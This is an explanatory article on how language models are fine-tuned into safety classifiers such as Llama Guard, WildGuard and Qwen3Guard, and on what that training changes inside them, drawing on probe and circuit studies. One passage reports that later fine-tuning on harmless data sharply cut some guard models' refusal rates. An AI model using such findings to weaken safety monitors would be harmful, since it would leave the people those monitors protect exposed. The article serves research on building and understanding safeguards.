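# What safety classification fine-tuning changes inside a language model

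## How a language model is turned into a safety classifier

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a language model trained further to judge whether text breaks a content policy. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Developers usually make a classifier by taking an existing general-purpose model, called the parent, and continuing its training on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights of both models can look for what fine-tuning changed. Benchmark scores show that the classifier has become good at labelling, but not whether it acquired new internal features, put old ones to a new use, or lost something unrelated.

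### From a conversation to a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that most later classifiers vary. The model, built at Meta from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, receives its input in a template with four parts: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of unsafe content categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The correct output is "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, with "O3", the code for criminal planning, on a second line. The same weights classify both user messages and chatbot replies, and the wording of the instruction determines which they check.

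The model turns the filled template into a verdict in one forward pass. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each token a vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues describe in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), each vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 blocks. Each block adds to the vector twice, and the running total is called the residual stream.

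The first addition comes from the attention layer, a set of attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, matches it against keys at that position and earlier ones, and brings over a weighted mix of the values from those positions. This is how information about "steal" reaches the end of the template. The second addition comes from the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. It expands the vector to 8,192 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Researchers usually model a feature, a property of the text such as "describes a theft", as a direction in the space of these vectors. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property.

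At the last position the output layer takes the final vector, h, and computes one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, as the dot product of h with that token's own weight vector w. A classifier's verdict turns on two of these logits. Their difference is the verdict margin:

m = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe) = (w_unsafe − w_safe) · h

A positive margin m means that "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe". Counting only these two tokens, the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of zero gives each a probability of 0.5. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of guard models on long documents, uses the same quantity, taking the largest logit for each verdict when several tokens could express it.

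The margin carries more information than the printed word. In *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LuisVasquezBSC ran Llama Guard 3 8B on an exchange about how to kill a process in Linux and obtained an "unsafe" probability of about 0.00004. If nearly all the remaining probability lay on "safe", the margin was about −10, far from an "unsafe" verdict despite the word "kill". The formula also shows that the last step is a linear reading of a single vector, so the difficult part of the classification has to happen in the blocks before it.

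### The training loss

Inan and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's preference data on harmlessness and used an internal Llama model to generate a mix of compliant and refusing replies. Meta's in-house red team labeled the results, producing 13,997 annotated prompts and responses. The researchers trained the classifier on three quarters of them for 500 steps, about one pass through the data.

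Training for the Llama Guard family minimises cross-entropy, and Fedorov and colleagues specify that only the answer tokens count towards it. With x for the filled template and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the correct answer, the loss on one example is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The policy and the conversation serve only as input, so the loss excludes their tokens. For a safe example, the target is little more than one word. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit at the answer word's position is the token's current probability, minus one if the token is the correct answer. Once the model reliably answers with one of the two words, training just raises the margin on unsafe examples and lowers it on safe ones. The loss has no term for the parent model's other abilities, so it would not show whether fine-tuning had damaged the model's arithmetic.

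The classifier is also trained to judge whether text violates the listed categories, rather than whether it is harmful in general. Inan and colleagues randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other altered examples, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The tiger reply is therefore unsafe under a list that includes criminal planning and safe under a list that omits it, so a model that detected only the harm in the text would get one of the two wrong. An experiment that gives a classifier or its parent model sentences without the policy tests a different and easier task.

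Among other things, training sets the boundary between what a model labels safe and unsafe, and this boundary can shift without the model learning anything new about harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers guard models built from Alibaba's Qwen3, compared two training sets in preliminary experiments. One was balanced between safe and unsafe examples, and the other had twice the proportion of safe examples. The second set made the model more permissive, and its label for some borderline test cases changed from unsafe to safe.

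Llama Guard 3-1B uses only 20 tokens in its answers: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14, the letter S, a comma, a newline and an end marker. Its parent's output layer has a weight vector for each of about 128,000 tokens. To make a compact version that could run on a phone, Fedorov and colleagues deleted the vectors for all but those 20, which reduced the layer from 262.6 million parameters to 40,960. Since each logit is computed from its own weight vector, this deletion by itself does not change the verdict margin. The ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B keeps its full output layer.

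Fedorov and colleagues also cut the model from 16 blocks to 12 and from 8,192 hidden units to 6,400, and stored its weights in 4 bits. On Meta's internal English test, the compressed model scored an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.904, against 0.899 for the uncompressed one. This is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it first appears, because the compressed model was also trained to imitate the outputs of a larger Llama Guard, which added 1.3 points over standard fine-tuning. A small output vocabulary also doesn't mean that the model needs little computation to reach a verdict. Fedorov and colleagues caution that verdicts on defamation, intellectual property or elections may depend on up-to-date facts about the world.

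### Current classifiers and their parents

Developers fine-tune in two main ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model's weights and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each selected matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling constant. The correction therefore has rank at most r.

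NVIDIA built *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) by training a rank-8 correction to only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. Based on the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 3.4 million trained parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. NVIDIA left the MLP layers unchanged, so anything new they compute must come from the original weights acting on altered input.

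Restricting the update in this way seems to have little effect on performance. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a classifier from the French company Mistral trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA's F1 score was slightly lower than full fine-tuning's on one validation set (87.1 against 87.8) and slightly higher on another (84.4 against 83.9).

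The table lists the parent models that the developers report. For the later Llama Guards, these come from Meta's model cards for *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *llama-guard-4-12b*. WildGuard's parent and training set size come from a survey of guard models in *TRACE* (2026), and Chen and colleagues list the same parent.

| Classifier | Parent | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | "safe" or "unsafe", then category codes |
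| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Same |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | Llama 4 Scout, pretrained | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Same; also accepts images |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Supervised fine-tuning, 86,759 examples | Harm labels for prompt and reply, plus a refusal label |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B, 4B, 8B (Alibaba) | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Supervised fine-tuning, 1.19 million examples | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", a category, and a refusal label for replies |
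| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LoRA, rank 8 | JSON with labels and category names |
| Shieldstral 3B (Mistral) | Ministral 3 3B Base | LoRA, then merging of checkpoints | A single "yes" or "no" token |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b, 120b (OpenAI) | gpt-oss of the same size | Post-training to reason from a supplied policy | Written reasoning, then a decision |

Qwen3Guard also has a streaming variant with an added classification head that labels a reply token by token as the chatbot produces it. Because the head is new, this variant is poorly suited to studying how fine-tuning changes a model's existing components.

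The model in the last row, gpt-oss-safeguard, has a broader task than the others. A developer gives it both the content and a written policy, which can be about anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies on fake product reviews or on gaming forum posts that discuss cheating. OpenAI contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. Llama Guard falls in between, since its input includes category descriptions but it was trained on labels made under one taxonomy.

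OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, starting with reinforcement fine-tuning that rewarded the model for matching the judgments of human experts. The verdict margin is harder to interpret in such a model because it depends on the reasoning the model writes before its decision as well as on the input.

### Why the choice of parent matters

A pretrained model has learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests and, usually, to decline harmful ones. Both can go by nearly the same name, and it is easy to pick the wrong one as the baseline. Write P for the pretrained weights, I for the instruction-tuned weights and G for a classifier fine-tuned from P. Then

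G − I = (G − P) − (I − P)

The first bracket is the effect of classification training, and the second is the full effect of instruction tuning with its sign reversed. A researcher who compares G with I may therefore conclude that the classifier lost an ability it never had. Comparing Qwen3Guard with pretrained Qwen3 would be the opposite mistake, because it would attribute the effects of instruction tuning to classification training.

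Chen and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 8B with the wrong base model. Meta fine-tuned it from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the baseline for all three of their Llama-based guards. They ranked attention heads by how much attention each gives to a harmful passage inside a long text, then correlated each guard's ranking with its baseline's. At the longest text length, Llama Guard 3 had the lowest correlation of the six guard-baseline pairs, 0.75. NVIDIA's two Nemotron guards, which do come from the Instruct model, had correlations of 0.96 (version 2, the highest of the six) and 0.88 (version 3, the one in the table above). The wrong baseline may account for some of that gap, though probably not all of it, since another guard reached only 0.79 against its listed parent.

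Using the Instruct model is practical because a pretrained model often does not answer the question. When Calvi and colleagues tested Ministral 3B on their fine-grained policy questions before fine-tuning, it never flagged a violation. A pretrained parent is therefore hard to score by its outputs, but it is still the model the classifier was fine-tuned from.

Some classifiers have no single parent model whose weights can be compared directly with theirs. Shieldstral's released weights are a merge of two fine-tuned checkpoints and Ministral 3B Instruct, which has a merge weight of 0.1. Shieldstral's fine-tuning began from the pretrained base, so the merge adds a little instruction tuning. Llama Guard 4 is a dense network that Meta pruned from Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, and its weights do not correspond one for one with Scout's.

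### Classifying and refusing

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests. Classification training covers the same subject and often uses the same data, but it teaches the model to produce different outputs. In a Hindi example from NVIDIA's documentation, a user asks for help getting an AK-47 for self-defence and the chatbot declines. A classifier should label the request unsafe and the reply safe, while a refusal-trained model should write the refusal itself.

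WildGuard and Qwen3Guard also label whether a reply is a refusal, which involves recognising refusals rather than producing them. In its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI recommends the safeguard models for labelling content and the original gpt-oss models for talking to users.

The objectives of refusal training and classification training can even conflict. To lower Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate, Meta added training prompts that are harmless but that language models are likely to reject. Classification training has to teach the model to label these prompts safe, even though refusal training tends to make models reject them.

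The model a classifier is fine-tuned from also determines how much refusal training it starts with. The Qwen Team used pretrained models to generate unsafe replies for its training data, because safety-aligned instruction-tuned models rarely produce them. Qwen3Guard itself is fine-tuned from instruction-tuned Qwen3, so a feature for harmful requests found inside it could be left over from Qwen3's safety training. That explanation is much less likely for Llama Guard 3, which is fine-tuned from a pretrained model.

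## Three views: new features, reweighted features, or damage

Researchers hold three views of what fine-tuning does inside a language model. The addition view is that training builds representations the parent model lacked, which for a safety classifier might be the categories of a content policy. The reweighting view is that the parent already represents harm, and training amplifies that representation or changes how later layers use it. The damage view is that narrow training overwrites or disturbs whatever the task does not need. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of fine-tuning, such as arithmetic or refusal training, and only a little comes from comparing a safety classifier with its parent.

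### Four prompts and four kinds of change

A toy model makes the differences exact. Suppose the parent's activation vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the text has a harmful topic and x₂ is 1 if the text is a request. The policy forbids anything that helps with car theft, so the first two prompts in the table are unsafe. Cases A to D are changes that fine-tuning might make.

| Prompt | Parent | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
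|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I steal a car?" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| "Stealing a car is easy with this trick." | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "How do I wash a car?" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "Washing a car is easy with this hose." | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Let the parent's verdict margin be x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where the constant stands in for the rest of the vector. The four margins are then 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the parent flags the request for help with stealing but misses the statement about stealing.

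Case A changes only the readout, to 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, and leaves the activations unchanged. The margins become 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and all four verdicts are right. Case B keeps the parent's readout and triples the first coordinate, which gives the same four margins. The activations differ between A and B, but no benchmark of their outputs could distinguish them. Both cases are reweighting, because A increases the readout's weight on the harm coordinate and B amplifies the coordinate itself.

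Case C adds a third coordinate, x₃, that is 1 only for the first prompt. On the addition view, x₃ is a new feature. One objection is that a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a model's activations) could already pick out that prompt in the parent model, because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 only there. A single MLP unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) would produce x₃ from x₁ and x₂.

However, the new coordinate lets a probe find texts with exactly one of the two properties, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals 1 for the two middle prompts and 0 for the others. No straight line separates those texts from the rest in the parent's two coordinates. Whether case C makes something newly readable therefore depends on which property the researcher asks about.

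Case D sets the second coordinate to 0, so the model can no longer distinguish requests from statements. On the damage view, this is a loss. The classifier can still get all four verdicts right if the constant moves from −1.5 to −0.5, so a safety benchmark would not detect the loss. On the reweighting view, D could look like an extreme adjustment that gives zero weight to a feature the policy ignores. Only a task that needs the erased information, such as deciding whether a text calls for an answer, would reveal the loss.

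### Reweighting: the parent already has what it needs

The reweighting view comes from two papers published within a few months of each other. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. Each prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with an unfinished sentence ("Box F contains the"). Llama-7B completed 66% of the prompts correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, reached 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes. A third version, Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on chat conversations, reached 67%.

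The researchers looked for the circuit behind this ability, a subset of components that can do the task without the others. They replaced the signal passing from one attention head to another with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They then dropped the heads that contributed little, which left 72. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, Llama-7B still scored 66%. With the same 72 heads, the two arithmetic models scored 73% and 72% and Vicuna scored 65%, which was between 88% and 97% of each full model's score. With random sets of 72 heads, the models scored almost nothing.

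Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of selected attention heads into Llama-7B from a version fine-tuned on arithmetic, while both models processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The rest of Llama-7B could use these outputs without any training, so fine-tuning had apparently improved them while keeping Llama-7B's internal format.

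Some of the results fit the addition view. When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly the 72 in the parent's circuit plus about a hundred more that did the same jobs. The copied signals came from these larger circuits, so the experiment does not separate the effect of stronger old heads from that of newly recruited ones. The researchers also treated every MLP layer as part of the circuit, so their method could not detect a new feature built there.

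Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, worked with small models whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled some from a program into transformer weights and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters, mostly a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting a's and adding one. This shortcut fails on ordinary strings.

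The model took the shortcut when b's had been very rare in pretraining and the learning rate was low. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count a's and lowered its score on the new task. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from its activations. Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a minor transformation such as "add one".

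In their third test, reverse fine-tuning, they trained a model back towards its original behaviour and measured how quickly it recovered. They first trained small story-writing models not to produce plot twists. One of these wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, its rate rose to 56% and the control's to 31%. The samples were probably tiny, since nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. The training loss is firmer evidence, and it also fell much faster in the models that had once been able to write twists.

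If the wrapper account holds for a safety classifier, most of the parent model survives under a thin layer of changes. If training wraps a shortcut, such as spotting alarming words, the classifier will do well only where alarming words and policy violations coincide. Llama Guard 3 confidently labels the question about killing a Linux process "safe", which suggests that it does more than spot alarming words. The wrapper itself is also new, even if it is small. The MLP unit that produces case C's third coordinate could be such a wrapper.

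Classifiers need little training, which is a further argument for reweighting. The original Llama Guard's training was short, and strengthening a signal that already separates harmful text reduces the loss faster than building one from nothing. Chen and colleagues' finding also supports reweighting. They compared guards with their baselines and found that guard training mainly amplified heads that already attended to harmful passages. *Agent Safety From Within*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, found that linear probes on internal states detected risky behaviour more reliably than guard models' verdicts did.

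*SafeEvo* (2026) offers related evidence about refusal from pretrained models with no safety training, which refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests. Each model contained a circuit, with under 1% of the parameters, that by itself refused every harmful request in a test on unfamiliar data. Disabling the circuit cut refusals to below 1%. Refusal training therefore has an existing circuit to strengthen. However, a high refusal rate on harmful requests does not alone show that the circuit can tell them from harmless ones, as a classifier must.

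*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), a study of refusal training, is harder to assign to one view. Jain, Lubana and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the wrapper paper, found that refusal training makes small changes to MLP weights. These changes act mainly on unsafe inputs and push the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters. Their small size favours reweighting, but if the separation was absent or weak in the parent, it could count as a new feature. The paper's examples also show how real policies differ from the toy one. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are both safe, so safety depends on the combination of task and topic, which Case C's third coordinate marks.

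### Addition: tasks the parent cannot do

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies chose tasks the parent model already did well, where fine-tuning would improve an existing mechanism. They instead fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did badly, and traced its circuit at successive points in training. The connections between components changed two to three times as fast as the components themselves. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had formed a new circuit.

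Their method may exaggerate the rewiring. They kept only the highest-scoring 5% of connections, so a connection could enter or leave the circuit because its score moved slightly across the cutoff, while a component presumably stays in as long as any one of its connections does. The result is also compatible with a compromise between the views, because a circuit with mostly old components and new connections is partly an addition and partly a reuse.

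How far this applies to safety classification depends on why the parent model fails. Ministral 3B never flagged a violation before it was fine-tuned into Shieldstral, which looks like the kind of failure Wang and colleagues had in mind. But a pretrained model may distinguish harmful text from harmless text well internally and still not answer a question about it. In that case, it lacks only the readout, as in case A.

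The best argument that fine-tuning adds new features to safety classifiers is that a company draws the boundary of a category such as "criminal planning" for its own purposes, and ordinary pretraining text gives a model little reason to represent that exact boundary. This argument is weaker for Llama Guard, which receives a description of each category along with the conversation and could compare the two using its reading ability from pretraining. A classifier that does not receive its policy as input has to store the boundaries in its weights, so it is more likely to contain new features.

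### Four meanings of "new feature"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Under the strictest useful definition, a feature is new if a linear probe can read a property of a text, such as "asks for help with a theft", in the classifier but not at any layer of the parent. Let h(x) be the parent's activation vector for text x at some layer. The property is linearly readable at that layer if there are weights u and a threshold c such that u · h(x) > c holds for texts with the property and fails for texts without it, including texts not used to train the probe. Real probes make errors, so a researcher has to decide in advance how large a gap in accuracy between the two models counts.

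A feature can also count as new if it has no matching latent in the parent. A latent is one unit of a learned dictionary that researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models and gives each latent a separate direction in each model. If the parent's direction has a length near zero, the latent appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025) shows that this can be an artefact of a common training penalty, which can shrink the parent's direction to nothing even when the parent uses the concept. With a different training method, Minder and Dumas still found latents specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, including several for different triggers of refusal. They consider the evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing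 abilities to be inconclusive.

A component is new if no attention head or MLP unit in the parent model did its job. The hundred or so extra heads in the arithmetic models nearly fit this definition, but similar heads were already doing the same work.

Lastly, a feature may have had no causal role before training. The parent might represent a property that its outputs don't depend on, in which case altering the feature would not change the parent's answer. If the toy parent's margin had not depended on x₁, case A would have given the harmful topic its first causal role without changing any activations.

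A feature can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for the latents most specific to models fine-tuned on narrow data. One of these models had learned false claims about baking. Its parent correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F for cakes, but said that they do once the researchers added the direction of one such latent to its activations. That latent had no good match in the parent, yet the parent's later layers responded to it.

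Kassem and colleagues interpreted similar results from models fine-tuned on harmful advice as a sign that the parent had a normally inactive ability. A more cautious reading is that the parent can use such a signal when someone supplies it, since the experiment does not show that the parent ever produces the signal itself. The effect was also less specific with another model, which had acquired a preference for cats, because the same procedure made the parent talk more about animals in general.

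### Damage: what the training loss does not protect

The damage view is that fine-tuning can harm the parent model's other abilities because the training loss does not reward keeping them. The strong form of this view is that even mild fine-tuning routinely disturbs those abilities.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such side effects in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained four copies of the model, each on a different task: logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The activations hardly changed direction, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.96 (1 means the same direction). Chopra then broke the activations into latents with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model. For the inference task, the similarity between the latents before and after training fell to 0.56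 at layer 22 of 26. Four of the ten latents that switched on or off most readily at that layer concerned computer code, which was not part of the task.

These numbers are small, and they measure features rather than performance, so a model whose code latents have changed may still program as well as before.

Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other three kinds, disrupts early layers most, with 30 affected latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. This difference seems to come from the counting method, which selects ten latents for each direction of change flagged as unusual. The analysis flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The overall similarity of the latents, 0.90 at layer 7 and 0.71 at layer 22, suggests that refusal training disrupts layer 22 more.

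In the wrapper experiments, probes could still recover the old count after fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probes lost some accuracy when the model had taken the shortcut. The same training data can therefore leave an old ability intact or erode it, depending on the learning rate.

Later training can damage classifiers. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instruction-following examples. WildGuard's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, but its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. The information was still there, but the model rarely acted on it. In IBM's Granite Guardian, the refusal rate fell from 85% to zero, and the measured separation also fell to zero.

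The test is poorly suited to classifiers because it counted refusals by keyword, while a classifier is meant to output a label. It also used only 20 harmful prompts. A separation of exactly zero would mean that harmful and harmless prompts had the same average activation, which looks more like a general breakdown or a measurement error than a selective loss of safety features.

### Different answers in different layers

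All three views could be true of one classifier. Fine-tuning might leave the early layers unchanged, amplify a harm feature in the middle layers, and add a policy category in later ones, while the ability to write long replies weakens because the classifier no longer uses it. *HARC* (2026) reports that safety representations vary with depth in Llama 3.1 8B, where the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers.

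Whether fine-tuning changed "only the readout" can depend on the layer examined, so any such claim has to specify one. Suppose fine-tuning makes the MLP at layer 20 respond three times as strongly to the harm coordinate. The activations entering layer 20 are the same as in the parent, so at that layer only the readout has changed, as in case A. But the MLP adds its output to the residual stream, which all later layers read. From layer 21 onwards, the harm signal is larger, as in case B, or has a new coordinate beside it, as in case C.

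The table gives each view's prediction for a safety classifier and its own parent, with results that would count against it.

| View | Prediction | Measurement that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The classifier represents policy distinctions that the parent does not represent at any layer. | Probes read the same distinctions equally well in the parent, and latents that looked exclusive to the classifier turn out to have matches there. |
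| Reweighting | The parent already represents the distinctions, and training changes their strength or their effect on the verdict. | Probes read a distinction well in the classifier but no better than chance at every layer of the parent, or the classifier stays accurate after researchers remove the harm features it inherited. |
| Damage | The classifier does worse than its parent on unrelated tasks, and properties irrelevant to the policy become harder to read. | Performance and probe accuracy on unrelated material match the parent's, or lost abilities return after far less training than a model without them would need. |

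## Could the parent model already tell harmful text from harmless?

If the reweighting view is right, the parent model's activations alone should be enough to sort harmful text from harmless text about as well as the finished classifier does. Researchers can test this before training the classifier, usually with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, follow a typical procedure. They run 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through a model and record the vector at every token of a chosen layer. They average over the tokens to get one vector per prompt, then rescale each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled vector z gets a score:

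s = w · z + b

The weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. Let y be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probe's estimated probability of harm. Logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ [−y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))]

The sum is the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes. The first term discourages large weights, and a smaller C makes it count for more. The language model stays frozen. A classifier's verdict margin is also a linear score of one vector, but classification training can change the vector as well as the weights.

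A probe must be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it. Each vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so with only a few hundred prompts a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels, including random ones. Shire and Kim fit each probe on 3,200 prompts, use the other 800 to choose C and the layer, and then measure performance on a separate set.

They measure how well a probe ranks prompts with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt.

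Averaging over tokens works badly for long texts, where one dangerous sentence barely changes the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tried two alternatives in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. One scores each token separately, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value of that average. The other appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information and uses only the vector at the final token. A good result with the appended question shows what the model can work out when asked, but the model may represent less than that when it is only reading the text.

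A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. If the toy parent's verdict margin ignored x₁, the coordinate for a harmful topic, a probe would still detect harmful topics perfectly. To show that the model uses x₁, a researcher would have to change x₁ and see whether the verdict changes.

### Parents against their own classifiers

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety classifiers with detectors built on the classifiers' parent models. The detector, SIREN, fits a linear probe at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It keeps the coordinates with the largest weights, joins them across layers and passes them to a small neural network. The table gives the average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and safe text) on seven benchmarks.

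| Parent | SIREN on the parent | Classifier's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN scores higher in every row, but Jiao and colleagues trained it on 236,528 examples from the training portions of the same seven benchmarks. That gave it an advantage because it could learn what each benchmark's annotators count as harmful, while the classifiers apply their developers' policies. With Qwen3 4B, SIREN's largest lead is on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (91.2 against 78.3), while Qwen3Guard is slightly ahead on two others. Familiarity with the labels doesn't fully explain SIREN's results, because it also did better on reasoning traces from a benchmark it had not trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8B models.

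An experiment in the appendix compares parent and classifier more fairly, because both get a readout fitted to the benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues retrained SIREN on the classifiers' activations. It scored 87.6 on Qwen3Guard 4B and 86.7 on its parent, and 87.1 on Llama Guard 3 8B and 86.3 on its parent. Classification training therefore raised SIREN's score by less than one point, while replacing Llama Guard's own verdict with the fitted readout raised the score by ten points.

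This is good evidence for reweighting, and it comes from classifiers and their actual parents. However, Jiao and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of under a point may be noise. Errors in the benchmark labels may also cap every detector's score at about 87, which would hide a real improvement. SIREN only separates harmful text from safe text, so the result does not cover policy categories.

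SIREN's final network is also nonlinear and combines many layers, whereas the previous section's stricter definition of a new feature depends on what a linear probe can read at a single layer. In Qwen3 4B, single-layer probes did best in the middle layers, scoring about 79, and worse at the last layer. Their best score is roughly four points below that of Qwen3Guard's verdict, but the right comparison would be with single-layer probes on Qwen3Guard, which Jiao and colleagues do not report.

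*LLM Guardrails Probing*, a collection of trained probes on Hugging Face, nearly provides that comparison. It includes single-layer logistic probes for Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B and for a pretrained Qwen3 model, all trained on Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's set of labelled safe and unsafe texts. However, the tables in its documentation give scores only for models without safety fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B-Base appears twice, with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.888 at different layers and no explanation for the difference. The pretrained model is also the wrong baseline, because the page lists the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B as Qwen3Guard's parent.

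### When the probe and the classifier learn from the same labels

A fairer contest gives both sides the same training data. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, trained their detector on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator takes the vector h at the last token of a prompt. At each layer it needs only the average vector of the safe prompts, the average of the harmful ones, and a matrix Σ that describes how the vectors vary around those averages. The distance from h to an average μ is

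d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

This distance gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary a lot. A prompt closer to the harmful average is more likely to be harmful. Because both distances use the same Σ, the points equally far from the two averages form a flat boundary, as with a linear probe. A weighted sum then combines the layers.

On eight benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts, the detector had an average F1 of 87.6 with Mistral 7B Instruct. WildGuard, which was fine-tuned from the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, scored 88.9. The comparison is not exact, but the model family and the labels are the same, and fine-tuning all of the model's weights added 1.3 points. With OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the detector scored 90.2, higher than WildGuard.

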